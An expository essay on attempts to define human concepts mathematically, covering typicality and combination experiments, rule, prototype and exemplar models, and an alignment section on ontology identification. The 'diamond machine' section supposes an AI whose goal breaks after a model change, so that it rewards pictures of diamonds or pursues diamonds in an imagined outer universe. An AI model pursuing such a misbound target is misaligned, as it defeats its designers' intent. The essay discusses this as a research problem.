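# Mathematical definitions of human concepts, and why none is yet accepted

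## What a mathematical definition of a human concept would have to be

A concept is what a mind uses to sort things, draw inferences about them and build thoughts. Someone who has the concept "dog" can tell dogs from foxes, guess that an unfamiliar dog will bark, and think that dogs chase cats. Psychologists, philosophers, logicians and computer scientists have described concepts mathematically as sets, points in a space, probability distributions or computer programs. Shani (2026), in *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts*, compares ten such frameworks and reports that there is "no agreed mathematics of concepts". That remark could mean several things, some of them trivial, and how much it matters depends on what a definition would have to supply.

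### Concepts, words, categories and properties

A concept differs from a word. The word "bank" expresses two concepts, one of a financial institution and one of the side of a river, and people seem to have concepts for which their language has no word. A concept also differs from the category it picks out. The concept of a dog picks out the category of all dogs, and a new litter of puppies enlarges that category without changing anyone's concept. The concept also differs from the property of being a dog, which dogs would still have if no minds were left to think about them. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Babylonian astronomers had two concepts of Venus and did not realise that both referred to one planet.

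A concept is harder to distinguish from a representation. A representation is an internal state, in a brain or a machine, that stands for something, and many researchers hold that a concept is a kind of representation. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke objected that the same concept may have different mental representations in different people.

A person also holds a body of information about dogs, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls a "conception". On this usage, two people who disagree about whether dogs dream have different conceptions but the same concept. Even a large mistake need not change the concept. A patient who wrongly thinks that arthritis can occur in muscles is still thinking about arthritis. A formula that captures what people know about dogs may therefore describe the conception well without defining the concept.

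The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) sorts theories of what concepts are into three families. Cognitive scientists mostly take a concept to be a mental representation, one of the parts from which the brain builds thoughts. Philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein say a concept is an ability, such as the ability to tell cats from everything else and to draw certain inferences about them. They suspect that an inner symbol explains nothing, because the symbol's meaning would also need explaining. Others, including Peacocke, take concepts to be abstract objects, the meanings that words express, which exist whether or not anybody grasps them. If a concept is a representation, a mathematical definition has to pick out physical states. An ability looks more like a function from situations to responses. An abstract object might itself be a mathematical object, but we would then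 need to explain how a brain can grasp it.

### The mathematical vocabulary

Most proposals use the same few mathematical tools. Suppose somebody glimpses an animal at dusk. A probability distribution gives each possibility a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1, such as 0.7 for a dog, 0.2 for a fox and 0.1 for a cat. Entropy measures the average uncertainty in bits. Its formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the possibilities, which gives about 1.16 bits here. If the animal moves into the light and is clearly a dog, the entropy falls to zero.

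The animal's outline, gait and bark are observables, which the onlooker can measure. The kind of animal is a latent variable, which the onlooker posits to explain why that outline, gait and bark occur together. The kind is hidden even when the dog is in plain view, because the onlooker has to infer it. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* makes the same point about balls, arguing that the eye receives patches of colour, from which the mind infers both the particular ball and the general kind, along with expectations about rolling and bouncing. Statisticians have long disagreed about how seriously to take such variables. In a passage that *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes, Brian Everitt held that calling verbal ability "whatever certain tests have in common" is only shorthand for the correlations among the scores. If he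 is right, a definition of concepts as latent variables describes a model of the data, and it takes a further argument to show that it describes anything in a person's head.

A vector representation assigns each item a list of numbers, so that similarity can be measured geometrically. If "dog" is at (3, 4) and "fox" is at (4, 3), the cosine of the angle between the two vectors is 24/25, or 0.96, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Language models use lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which are set during training.

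An intervention forces one variable to take a chosen value to see what changes as a result. This differs from observation. Seeing a collar on an animal is evidence that the animal is a dog, but putting a collar on a fox does not turn it into a dog. Researchers also intervene inside neural networks. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) describes replacing a network's probability for a concept with a constant, which lets a user estimate how much that concept affects the final answer.

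### Four things a definition must supply

With these tools it is easy to write down an object and call it a concept. A full definition needs more:

1. Type: what kind of mathematical object a concept is.
2. Identity: the condition under which two concepts are the same concept.
3. Possession: what makes the object the concept of this particular person.
4. Test: what evidence would show that the claim is right or wrong.

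Researchers use "concept" for different types of thing. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998), psychologists tend to mean an internal representation, and logicians a set of possible objects or a function over them. Philosophers of mind have proposed properties, senses, rules of inference and abilities. There may be no single right type. The psychologist Hampton argues that similarity holds many everyday concepts together, which suits them to a spatial model, but that natural kinds, abstract concepts and logical or mathematical concepts may be constituted differently. A definition could still cover them all if it gave the type for each sort of concept and a reason why they all count as concepts.

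Simple proposals fail first at determining when two concepts are the same. If a concept is the set of things it applies to, then "George Orwell" and "Eric Blair" express the same concept, because they refer to the same man. Yet a reader can learn something from being told that Orwell is Blair, and nothing from being told that Orwell is Orwell. Peacocke turned this difference into a criterion that two concepts are distinct if and only if swapping one for the other somewhere in a complete thought can change whether the thought is informative. Definitions that use finer objects separate too many concepts. If a concept is an exact list of numbers, or depends on everything its owner believes, then hardly any two people share one, and it becomes unclear what they share when they talk about dogs. A definition therefore has to tolerate some differences, and state how much and in which respects.

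Unlike a definition of "triangle", a definition of human concepts has to say what it is for someone to have one. There are vastly more sets of animals than anyone has thought of, so the definition must say what links one of those sets, and not a similar one, to a given person. The person's behaviour alone might be enough, or there might have to be an internal state with the right content. These two answers give different results in an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. It can make sense to say that a chess program thinks it good to bring the queen out early, although nothing in its code represents that idea. What a machine's internal states mean to a person also depends on the person. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) includes a particular human observer's vocabulary in its definition of an interpretable machine, because observers differ in expertise. It also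 requires that the observer can anticipate how a change in the world will affect the machine's representation. For example, an observer shown a photograph of a dog should know which component of the representation stands for the dog and how it would change if somebody deleted the dog from the picture.

Finally, there must be a way to test the definition. *A Test Suite for Concepts* criticizes one prominent line of research for tying its mathematics only loosely to its examples, and calls for working through many concrete concepts with some precision. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, set a more ambitious target, an "abstraction thermometer", which is an algorithm that reliably finds the abstractions in an environment and writes them out in a standard format.

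Even a modest test of a definition can give misleading results. Shani turned nine mathematical frameworks into procedures for sorting the same items and compared the results with human sorting. The procedures disagreed most about the crowbar, which people classify as a carpenter's tool but four of the procedures classified as a bird. All four used the same word vectors, in which "crowbar" had a cosine of 0.735 with "crow" and no more than 0.32 with any other tool, because the vector for the whole word ended up near the words close to "crow". Their agreement therefore came from one shared error. Shani adds that a low score could result from the framework, the vectors, the auxiliary data or the programming, and does not show which. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* points out that even with good scores, several different assignments of concepts may fit the data and the model equally well,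 so choosing among them requires a criterion other than fit.

### In what sense no account exists

Researchers have built many formal models of parts of human concepts, and some predict well. In Shani's test, a classifier trained on human category labels reached an accuracy of 0.833 on items held back from training. The classifier models one thing people do with concepts reasonably well, but it leaves open when two people have the same concept of a tool, and whether anything in their heads resembles the classifier.

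No accepted definition yet supplies type, identity, possession and test together. Several proposals have advocates who think them close to complete, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes even the structure of concepts as unsettled. The lack of an accepted definition does not show that one is impossible. Some argue that it is, and a few philosophers go further and hold that psychology should drop the notion of a concept altogether, but those positions need a separate defence.

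Shani's comparison gives a rough measure of the gap. It lists thirteen operations that recur across psychology, animal cognition and AI, such as judging similarity, combining concepts, and revising a concept in the light of new evidence, and marks which ones each framework supports "naturally", meaning with a standard construction and few added assumptions. Geometry and probability do best, with five each. The count doesn't prove that any framework is inadequate, because the marks are one researcher's judgement, Shani doesn't claim the list is complete, and a framework can often perform an operation once somebody extends it. The notation is perhaps more telling, because it specifies what one can do with concepts without defining what they are. For example, Shani writes similarity as a function S: C × C → [0, 1], which takes two concepts from a set C and returns a number from 0 to 1, but leaves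 open what the members of C are.

### The diamond machine

Alignment theorists, who study how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, want a mathematical definition of human concepts because people state goals in terms of them. For example, a machine with a goal about diamonds needs something in its model of the world that counts as a diamond, and it must still have this after the model changes.

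*Ontology identification*, a tutorial on the problem, uses diamonds as its example because they seem to allow a crisp definition. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. Programmers who know about atoms but not nuclei might build a machine whose model represents each carbon atom as a basic object of type 6, with a list of the atoms it bonds to. They write a goal that counts every type-6 object whose list contains exactly four type-6 objects. Later the machine learns nuclear physics and adopts a model built from protons, neutrons and electrons. The new model has no type-6 objects, so the goal no longer refers to anything in it, even though the diamonds in the world have not changed.

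A person in this position would say that a carbon atom has turned out to be a nucleus with six protons, plus its electrons, and would carry on. The tutorial calls the task of making a machine do the same the utility rebinding problem, and says that no candidate formula for it exists. The obvious shortcuts fail. A goal defined over camera images would reward pictures of diamonds. If the programmers allow only hypotheses built from classical atoms, the simplest one that fits the results of quantum experiments is a universe containing a gigantic computer made of atoms, which simulates quantum physics and feeds the output to the machine's camera. The machine would then try to make diamonds in that outer universe. Asking its programmers what they meant might not help, because its definition of a programmer might have failed in the same way.

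A machine could also break the link by finding a more efficient way to represent diamonds, long before it revised its theory of matter.

De Blanc (2011) named this problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* and tried a formal repair. An ontology here is the set of states or objects an agent uses to model the world. An ontological crisis occurs when the agent replaces its ontology and its old goal is no longer well defined. Let O₀ be the set of states in the old model and O₁ the set in the new one, and let the goal U assign a number to each state in O₀. De Blanc looks for a map φ that takes each state in O₁ to a probability distribution over O₀. The value of a new state is then the average of U under that distribution, written U ∘ φ.

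To choose φ, De Blanc pairs it with a second map in the other direction and asks that each model simulate the other. Translating a state from the new model into the old one, predicting the effect of an action there, and translating the prediction back should give the same result as predicting directly in the new model. The two models should also give the same predictions for the agent's sensor readings. A computer program searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total mismatch, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as one becomes a worse approximation to the other.

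In the worked example, an agent believes that a corridor has four cells. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to be at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, and split the new middle cell almost evenly between the two old inner cells. The translated goal assigned 1 to the right end and 0 to every other cell, which agrees with common sense.

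The method succeeded partly because of the goal. The right end has its own sensor reading, which identifies it in both models. If the goal had been to stand in the second cell from the left, the same map would have assigned full value to the second cell and about half to the middle one, and the method provides no way to tell whether half is correct. De Blanc presents the procedure as ad hoc. It works only for models with finitely many states and becomes intractable for large ones.

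A deeper difficulty, which better search would not remove, is that rebinding a term can settle a question of value that nobody had considered. Once the diamond machine's model includes neutrons, the machine has to decide whether carbon-14, which bonds like ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, counts as carbon. The old goal does not answer this, because the question could not be expressed in the old model. *Ontology identification* compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person once "person" has to be spelled out in terms of brain regions and abilities.

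Diamonds are easier to define than "harm" or "consent". *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* considers the extreme case in which human concepts have no faithful translation into a system's internal terms. Nobody could then give the system human values, or even have it reliably follow instructions, because its internal terms could not express what the instructions meant. Nothing so extreme is known to be true of present systems, but some mismatch is real. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) cites work that found concepts absent from human games in AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess. Expert players could understand these concepts but struggled to learn the ones that conflicted with their own sense of good play.

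The main current reply to the ontology problem is John Wentworth and David Lorell's paper *Natural Latents* (2025), which looks for conditions that guarantee a term from an old theory can be translated into a new one. When the old theory correctly predicted two parts of the world, and the new theory uses its own latent variables to explain all the interaction between them, a term is guaranteed to translate if it meets two conditions on how it relates to the observables. The paper argues that these conditions are both necessary and sufficient for that guarantee.

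## Facts about human concepts that a definition must fit

Psychologists have gathered evidence about human concepts since the 1970s. Seven of their findings bear on whether those concepts meet the conditions in *Natural Latents* or those of any other proposed definition.

A definition need not predict all seven findings by itself. Its defender can argue that a finding reflects people's conceptions or the workings of memory rather than the concept, but must then give some account of how the finding arises.

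### Graded membership

In 1975 the psychologist Eleanor Rosch asked 209 native English speakers to rate how good an example each of 565 items was of its category, across ten categories. The scale ran from 1 for the most typical to 7 for the least (*Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?*, 2021). They rated an orange as a very typical fruit and a squash as a less typical one. Rosch and Mervis contrast this with the older assumption that an item is either in a category or out of it, which does not allow for a chair being a better example of furniture than a radio.

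Typicality ratings predict other behaviour. People are faster to confirm that a robin is a bird than to confirm that an unusual bird is one. They also generalise more readily from typical members. For example, learning a fact about dogs makes them more confident that it holds for other mammals than learning the same fact about whales does.

People might rate some members of a category as better examples than others even if the category has a sharp boundary, so such ratings don't show that the boundary is blurred. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, therefore asked people to decide whether items belonged to categories. Thirty Princeton students judged 540 pairs, such as apple and fruit, in two separate sessions, and 24 other students rated how typical the items were. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not, and they gave the same answers the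 second time. They disagreed about items of middling typicality, such as bookends, and individual students often reversed their earlier answers.

The students' changes to their own answers matter more than their disagreements with each other. If each student had a sharp boundary in a different place, they would disagree with each other, but each would be consistent. McCloskey and Glucksberg concluded that natural categories are fuzzy sets with no clear boundary, but their data also allow for a boundary whose location people are unsure of. Either way, a definition that gives a fixed yes or no for every item needs something extra to explain why people change their answers.

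Borderline items are common. *Nature of Categories*, a textbook chapter, reports that people only just included sinks as kitchen utensils and only just excluded sponges. For vegetables, they only just included seaweed and only just excluded tomatoes. The judgments formed a continuum with no obvious gap at which to draw a line.

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) combines the classic ratings into one data set of 1,049 items in 34 categories and compares it with more than 40 language models. The models' groupings of words matched the human categories well above chance, but for most models the correlation with human typicality was below 0.2. A system can therefore sort things roughly as people do and still misjudge how typical each one is of its category.

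### Typicality without borderline cases

A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, but this doesn't show that a penguin is only partly a bird, because people also rate some examples as better than others in categories with no borderline cases. In *What some concepts might not be*, Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983) repeated Rosch's experiments with "odd number", "even number", "female" and "plane geometry figure" alongside ordinary categories such as fruit and vehicles. In every category, people gave graded ratings and verified the better examples faster. In a third experiment, new participants were asked whether membership in each category was a matter of degree. They judged that being an odd number was not, but still rated some odd numbers as better examples than others.

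People will say that 400 is a better even number than 798. Walkington, Cooper and colleagues (2018), in *Middle School Students' and Mathematicians' Judgments of Mathematical Typicality*, found that such judgments can have more than one meaning. They asked both groups to rate how common a number or shape is in everyday life, and how likely it is that what holds for it also holds for others of its kind. Mathematicians distinguished between the two. An equilateral triangle is the familiar sort of triangle, but its many special properties make it a poor guide to triangles in general. Middle school students mostly gave the same ratings on both questions.

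A graded rating is therefore not evidence that the concept itself is graded. This weakens the argument based on Rosch's ratings, but not the one based on students who changed their minds about bookends.

For ordinary categories, typicality and membership are closely correlated. In *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, Hampton (1998) reanalysed McCloskey and Glucksberg's published figures for 482 items and found that average typicality accounted for about 86% of the variance in how often people accepted an item as a member. However, people accepted whales, porpoises and seals as fish less often than their typicality predicted, and tomatoes and olives as fruit more often than predicted. Among candidate fish with typicality scores between 5 and 6, the proportion of people who accepted the item as a fish ranged from 0.2 to 0.9.

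Hampton's explanation is that people give more weight to outward appearance when they rate typicality, and more to an item's underlying nature when they decide what it is. Familiarity and association also seem to affect the ratings. Animals such as the lamprey score low because people don't know them, and orange juice scores too high as a fruit because people associate it with fruit. A formula that reproduced every typicality rating exactly would also reproduce some of these effects, which is a reason not to aim for a perfect fit.

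### Pet fish and other combinations

People understand phrases they have never met before, and the usual explanation is that they build the meaning of a phrase from the concepts in it. But how typical something is of the combined concept does not depend in any simple way on how typical it is of each part. A guppy is a poor example of a pet compared with a dog, and a poor example of a fish compared with a trout, but it is an excellent example of a pet fish. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore argued from cases like this that concepts cannot be prototypes, meaning summaries of what typical members are like, because prototypes don't combine as concepts must.

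People's judgments about what belongs to a combined concept do not always follow the rules for combining sets. The guppy doesn't show this, because it is both a pet and a fish, and only its typicality is a problem for sets. Hampton (2017), in *Compositionality and Concepts*, reviews experiments that do show it. In one of them, 36 people judged whether each of 43 activities was a sport and whether it was a game. Four weeks later they judged which activities were "sports which are games" or "games which are sports". If these phrases pick out the overlap of two sets, nobody should accept an activity that they had earlier excluded from one of the sets. Yet people accepted 25% of the activities that they had called games but not sports, and 54% of those that they had called sports but not games. *Overextension in Verb Conjunctions*, which reports the same effect for combinations of verbs, gives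 the example of chess, which people say is not a sport but then accept as a sport which is also a game.

Careless answering would produce errors in both directions, but people rejected only 11% of the activities they had earlier placed in both categories. People also do not treat "weapons which are tools" as equivalent to "tools which are weapons", although the overlap of two sets does not depend on their order.

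Categories joined by "or" raise a similar problem. In Hampton's study, nobody called a mushroom a fruit and half called it a vegetable, but 90% called it a fruit or a vegetable. No ordinary assignment of probabilities can reproduce those three figures, because the probability of "A or B" is never more than the sum of the probabilities of A and B, which here is 0.5. People sometimes make the opposite error, leaving an item out of an "or" category although they have accepted it in one of the parts (Hampton, 1988, *Disjunction of natural concepts*).

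Combined concepts also acquire features that neither part has. When people describe pets which are birds, they mention living in cages and talking, which they do not list for pets or for birds. They leave out being cuddly, a feature of pets, and flying south in winter, a feature of birds. Some of these differences must come from what people know about parrots and budgerigars, so no operation on the two original concepts alone could produce them all. A definition has to explain both how people understand endless new phrases and why their interpretations differ from what set logic would give.

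### Categories made for a purpose

Birds share many features that tend to occur together, such as feathers, wings and nests. In *Ad hoc categories*, Barsalou (1983) studied categories that lack such a cluster. For example, children, a dog, a stereo and a blanket have little in common except that they are all things to save from a burning house. Barsalou calls such categories ad hoc because people put them together to serve a goal and may never have thought of them before.

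In his first experiment, people read a short scene, then the name of a category and six items. The categories included "ways to escape being killed by the Mafia" and "things that could fall on your head". People picked out the items that belonged, then ranked all six by how good a member each was. Across the experiments, typicality was as pronounced in ad hoc categories as in common ones. The main difference was that ad hoc categories were linked much more weakly to their members in memory.

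So the gradient cannot come only from long experience with a cluster of similar things. Barsalou suggested that people compare any item with whatever the category is for or about, and that this comparison creates a gradient whenever they make it. He studied a small sample of categories and drew no conclusion about all ad hoc ones. But even a few are a problem for a definition that identifies concepts with regularities already present in the environment, since nothing in the environment groups a child with a stereo.

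Familiar concepts also shift with context. In Barsalou's example, "basketball" always brings roundness to mind, but it brings floating to mind only when water is involved. A cook may count squid and oysters as "fish", and the fishing industry once included whales. Biology doesn't settle which category is correct, because, as Hampton notes, the animals we call fish do not form a group with a single common ancestor that biological theory recognises. A definition must either make the concept a function of the context or explain how one stable concept yields different answers in different settings.

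### How far people share a concept

Average typicality ratings hide considerable variation between people. Barsalou reported in 1987 that the averages had a reliability above 0.90, while any two individuals' ratings correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.6. Ratings also differ between groups. *Exploring Category Structure with Contextual Language Models and Lexical Semantic Networks* (2023) compares Rosch's American ratings with ratings collected in Britain in 2005. The younger and older British groups' ratings correlated at 0.857 with each other, but at only 0.656 and 0.574, respectively, with Rosch's. The American and British studies used different procedures, so nationality and the thirty years between them may not explain the whole gap.

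Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, tried to count the variants of a concept directly. They gave each of 1,799 people in the United States a single word, either one of ten animals or one of ten politicians. A person given "finch" answered questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or to a penguin. The nine other animals form 36 such pairs, and each pair appeared twice. People gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, so their judgments were fairly stable.

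The researchers then grouped people by their pattern of answers. Their statistical method, called a Chinese restaurant process, does not fix the number of groups in advance. It initially favors few groups and adds more only if the answers justify them. With three people, for example, it gives a starting probability of 1/3 to the arrangement in which all three belong together and 1/6 to each of the four other arrangements. It then weights each arrangement by how well it predicts the answers, assuming that people in the same group answer alike apart from noise. The researchers matched the assumed noise to the 88% consistency so that wavering alone would not create extra groups.

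With up to 100 people per word, the method found 5 to 13 variants for the animals and 9 to 19 for the politicians. To estimate how many variants the sample had missed, the researchers borrowed a technique that ecologists use to count unseen species. In its basic form the estimate is

S = S_obs + ((n − 1)/n) × f₁²/(2f₂),

where S_obs is the number of groups found, n the number of people, f₁ the number of groups with one member and f₂ the number with two. If 100 people fell into ten groups, four of them with one member and two with two, the estimate would be about 14. A refined version of this formula gave figures of up to about 50. The paper's headline claim is that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants, which for the animals seems to lean on this extrapolation.

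The chance that two random people fell into the same group was about 14 to 70% for an animal and 13 to 33% for a politician. In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions such as "Is a finch smart?" Their answers showed 6 to 11 variants for the animals. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people were divided on whether seals are graceful.

People were largely unaware of how many others shared their answers. On each question, they also guessed how many people in 100 would agree with them. They guessed about two thirds whenever actual agreement was between roughly 0 and 80%, so even people whose answer almost nobody shared expected to be in the majority.

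How much this shows depends on whether the groups have different concepts or only different conceptions of the same thing. Two people who disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin may still apply the word "finch" to exactly the same birds, and may then differ only in their conceptions of finches. Marti and colleagues accept that similarity judgments do not capture everything a person knows about a concept, and they expect that more questions would reveal more variants. That makes it harder to say how much difference a definition should tolerate between two people with the same concept.

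### Causes and hidden natures

Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin argued in 1985 that overall resemblance isn't enough to explain how people sort things into categories, although all the findings so far could suggest that it is. As Hampton (1998) presents their view, an item belongs to a category if it fits the causal explanation that holds the category together, much as a doctor diagnoses the illness that best accounts for the symptoms.

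Frank Keil's studies of children, published in 1989, supported the same conclusion. As children grew older, they seemed to rely less on surface resemblance and more on a theory of what makes a thing the kind of thing it is, and even fairly young children understood that an animal's parents determine its species. Hampton objects that such a change may alter what a concept contains without altering its form. A child who learns that parentage matters might add parentage to the features being compared.

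Lance Rips ran a sharper test with adults, who read about a creature that changes from a birdlike form into an insectlike one. When hazardous chemicals caused the change, people judged the altered creature more similar to an insect but more likely to be a bird. When the change was a normal stage of growing up, they judged the young creature more similar to a bird but more likely to be an insect. Judgments of similarity and category therefore differed, and the direction of the difference depended on the cause of the change. Hampton accepts this as prima facie evidence against the view that people classify by resemblance alone, but notes that participants often disagreed about what the creature was, and that each of them answered all the questions and may have felt pushed to answer them differently.

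People don't always give hidden causes the most weight when they classify things. When Hampton described an animal that had two zebra parents but looked and behaved like a horse after a special diet, only a third of participants said it was really a zebra. Only a third said that a fruit from an orange tree was really an orange if it had grown to look and taste like a lemon. Some participants may have supposed that a diet can change an animal's inner nature, in which case they were still using a causal theory, though not a biologist's. Barbara Malt found that whether people call a liquid water depends on where it came from and what it is for, as well as on its chemistry. A definition therefore has to let origins and causes affect membership without making them decisive for everyone.

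### Abstract and evaluative concepts

Most of these experiments used words for animals, foods, activities and household objects. Much less evidence bears directly on concepts such as "fairness", the kind people most want a machine to respect.

Moral concepts share some of these problems. Marti and colleagues list "equity" and "peace" among the words whose meaning people dispute, and cite earlier findings that moral concepts and language vary with political outlook. But fairness raises a further difficulty. Suppose two people earn $80 together, and one worked three hours and the other worked one. One of them thinks a fair split is $40 each, and the other thinks it is $60 to $20. They agree about every fact of the case, so no further observation of the hours or the money will settle their disagreement. A survey could establish which split more people call fair, but the person in the minority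 would not have to accept that this shows which split is fair.

Institutions often set the boundary of a concept when something important depends on it. Legislatures define murder and theft, and in 1893 the United States Supreme Court ruled that a tomato was a vegetable for tax purposes. In 2015 a dispute over whether bridge is a sport reached the English High Court, because sports could receive lottery grants. An institution cannot settle what is fair in the way it can settle who gets a grant, because people can still ask whether its ruling was fair, and they seem to be using the same concept when they do.

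### The seven tests

1. Membership is graded, and people change their answers about borderline cases.
2. Typicality differs from membership, and appears even where membership is all or nothing.
3. Concepts combine into endless new ones, but neither typicality nor membership combines by set logic.
4. Concepts shift with context, and people can build new ones to suit a goal.
5. People who use the same word differ measurably in what they associate with it, and overestimate how far others agree.
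6. Beliefs about causes and origins affect what people count as a member, alongside appearance.
7. Some concepts are abstract or evaluative, and people can disagree about how they apply while agreeing on all the other facts.

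## Concepts as rules, prototypes and stored examples

The oldest mathematical account of a concept, which psychologists call the classical view, equates it with a definition. For example, "bachelor" means an unmarried man. Being a man and being unmarried are each necessary, and together they are sufficient. The concept can then be written as a function f: X → {0, 1}, where X is the set of things under consideration and f gives 1 for bachelors and 0 for everything else.

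Defenders of this view must still say whether a concept is the function or the rule that computes it. In plane geometry, a triangle has three equal sides exactly when it has three equal angles, so "equilateral triangle" and "equiangular triangle" give the same function. Yet someone could understand both phrases and wonder whether they apply to the same triangles. If a concept is the rule, the two phrases express different concepts, as Peacocke's criterion requires.

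The standing objection to treating concepts as rules comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who looked in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) for something that all games have in common. Patience involves no competition between players. A child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it neither wins nor loses. Chess and tennis take different kinds of skill, and ring-a-ring-a-roses takes hardly any. Wittgenstein found only overlapping similarities, like those within a family.

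This doesn't show that "game" has no necessary and sufficient conditions. For any finite collection of things described by a fixed set of features, one can describe each game in full and join the descriptions with "or". All the games in the collection meet the resulting condition, and nothing else in it does, as long as no game matches a non-game on every feature. But such a rule is just a list, and it would not help anyone recognise a new game. The difficulty is finding a rule short enough for a person to learn and general enough to cover games that person has never seen.

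Some words may have no such rule. *Fundamentally Fuzzy Concepts Can't Have Crisp Definitions*, a blog post, gives the example of "cooperation", though its author expresses low confidence in the argument. People may have extended the word from one practice to another over a long and partly accidental history. A formula that fitted every use would then have to be long enough to encode those accidents.

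### How long a rule is

A concept's Boolean complexity is the number of literals in the shortest rule that picks out the same things, where a literal is one mention of a feature. Suppose that creatures are either large or small, and either dark or light. The rule "large and dark, or large and light" has four literals, but it reduces to "large", so the concept's complexity is one. The rule "large and dark, or small and light" cannot be shortened, so its concept has a complexity of four.

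In *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000), the psychologist Jacob Feldman tested whether this number predicts how hard a concept is to learn. His 215 participants saw drawings of amoebas that differed in three or four yes-or-no features, such as the size and shading of their nuclei. They viewed every possible amoeba for 10 to 20 seconds, sorted into members and non-members of a species, and then classified the amoebas one at a time. Across 41 logically distinct types of concept, accuracy fell as complexity rose. People also did better when the species was the smaller of the two groups. Together, the two factors explained about half of the variance in accuracy.

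The advantage for smaller groups may explain why people learn "large and dark" more easily than "large or dark", although each rule has two literals. "Large and dark" picks out one of the four possible kinds of creature, while "large or dark" picks out three. Without this explanation, the difference had seemed to show that logical length does not determine difficulty.

Feldman also reported that his complexity measure exactly matched the results of a well-known experiment from 1961, in which Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins taught people six types of concept built on three features. People found type I easiest, then type II, then types III, IV and V, which were about equally hard, and finally type VI. Feldman gives their complexities as 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10. However, no practical method always finds the shortest rule, and his approximate methods missed it for at least two of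 the types. In the notation used here, a, b and c are the three features, a′ means "not a", and + means "or". Feldman's rule for type III is a′(bc)′ + ab′c, which has six literals, but a′c′ + b′c picks out the same four objects with only four. For type IV, a′(b′ + c′) + b′c′ needs only five. On the corrected figures, type III is no more complex than type II, although people find it harder, so the match is only approximate. The trend across all 41 types does not depend on these two formulas, but it does depend on the same approximate methods.

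*The logic of human learning* (Chater, 2000), a commentary published with the experiment, called the result important but asked how far it would extend beyond concepts built from yes-or-no features. *Categorization Under Complexity* (Fass and Feldman, 2002) found that a related measure of length also predicted learning for a wide range of concepts defined on two dimensions, including highly irregular ones. Both experiments show that a concept with a short rule is easier to learn, and a good theory of how people store concepts should explain why. Neither shows that people store the shortest rule once they have learned the concept.

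### Prototypes

The prototype view defines a concept by a central point p, which summarises the typical members, and a measure of distance from it. How well a thing x fits the concept depends on the distance d(x, p). A common measure of fit is exp(−d), which equals 1 at the prototype and falls towards zero further away. Games, for example, need no shared property on this view, because two games can both be close to the prototype while differing from it in different respects.

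Suppose items vary along a single dimension, such as length in centimetres. Category A has examples at 1 and 2, and category B has examples at 5 and 6. If each prototype is the average of its category's examples, the prototypes lie at 1.5 and 5.5. A new item at 3 has a similarity of exp(−1.5) ≈ 0.22 to A's prototype and exp(−2.5) ≈ 0.08 to B's. If the probability that someone calls the item an A equals A's share of the total similarity, that probability is about 0.73.

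### Stored examples

In 1978 Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer proposed that people classify new things by comparing them with individual examples they remember, without forming any average. Robert Nosofsky developed this idea in 1986 into the generalized context model, which gives the probability of assigning an item x to category A rather than B. In a simple form it is

P(A | x) = Σₐ s(x, a) / [Σₐ s(x, a) + Σ_b s(x, b)],

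where a runs over the stored examples of A and b over those of B. The similarity between two items is

s(x, y) = exp(−c · d(x, y)), with d(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ |xₖ − yₖ|.

Here xₖ is the item's value on dimension k, such as its length or weight. The number wₖ is how much attention a person gives that dimension, and c sets how quickly similarity falls with distance.

On the same line, the item at 3 is 2 units and 1 unit from the examples of A. With c and the single weight both set to 1, its summed similarity to A is exp(−2) + exp(−1), or about 0.50. It is 2 and 3 units from the examples of B, so its summed similarity to B is about 0.19. The probability of A is therefore 0.50/(0.50 + 0.19), or about 0.73.

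This is the same figure that the prototype model gave. With this measure of similarity, the two models agree for every item between the two groups, so no number of such items could show which model is right. The models can give different probabilities when a category has more than one cluster. Spoons, for instance, tend to be either small and metal or large and wooden, and the average spoon would be medium-sized and made partly of each material. If the examples of A are at 1 and 9 and the examples of B are at 4 and 6, both averages are 5, so the prototype model gives every item a probability of 0.5 of being an A. The generalized context model gives an item at 1 a probability of about 0.95, because one of the stored examples of A is also at 1.

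Stored examples can also account for typicality. *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* explores the idea that people judge how typical an item is by its summed similarity to all stored members of a category. In the original example, an item at 1.5 scores about 1.21 for category A, and the item at 3 scores 0.50.

The attention weights make the model very flexible. Nosofsky and Johansen argue that it can reproduce behaviour that looks like following a rule or using a prototype, because similarity changes as people attend to different dimensions. Someone who gives all their attention to size will sort by size, just as if they had learned the rule "large". Attention weights also allow the model to predict that type VI is harder to learn than type I, because type VI requires attention to all three features and type I to only one. This weakens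 an objection based on Feldman's amoebas: if people merely memorised examples, it might seem that a complex species should be no harder to learn than a simple one with the same number of members. For this reason, *The Simplicity Principle in Human Concept Learning* says that theories based on stored examples give simplicity surprisingly little role. However, the model's flexibility also makes it harder to refute, because it can reproduce the behaviour that rival theories predict.

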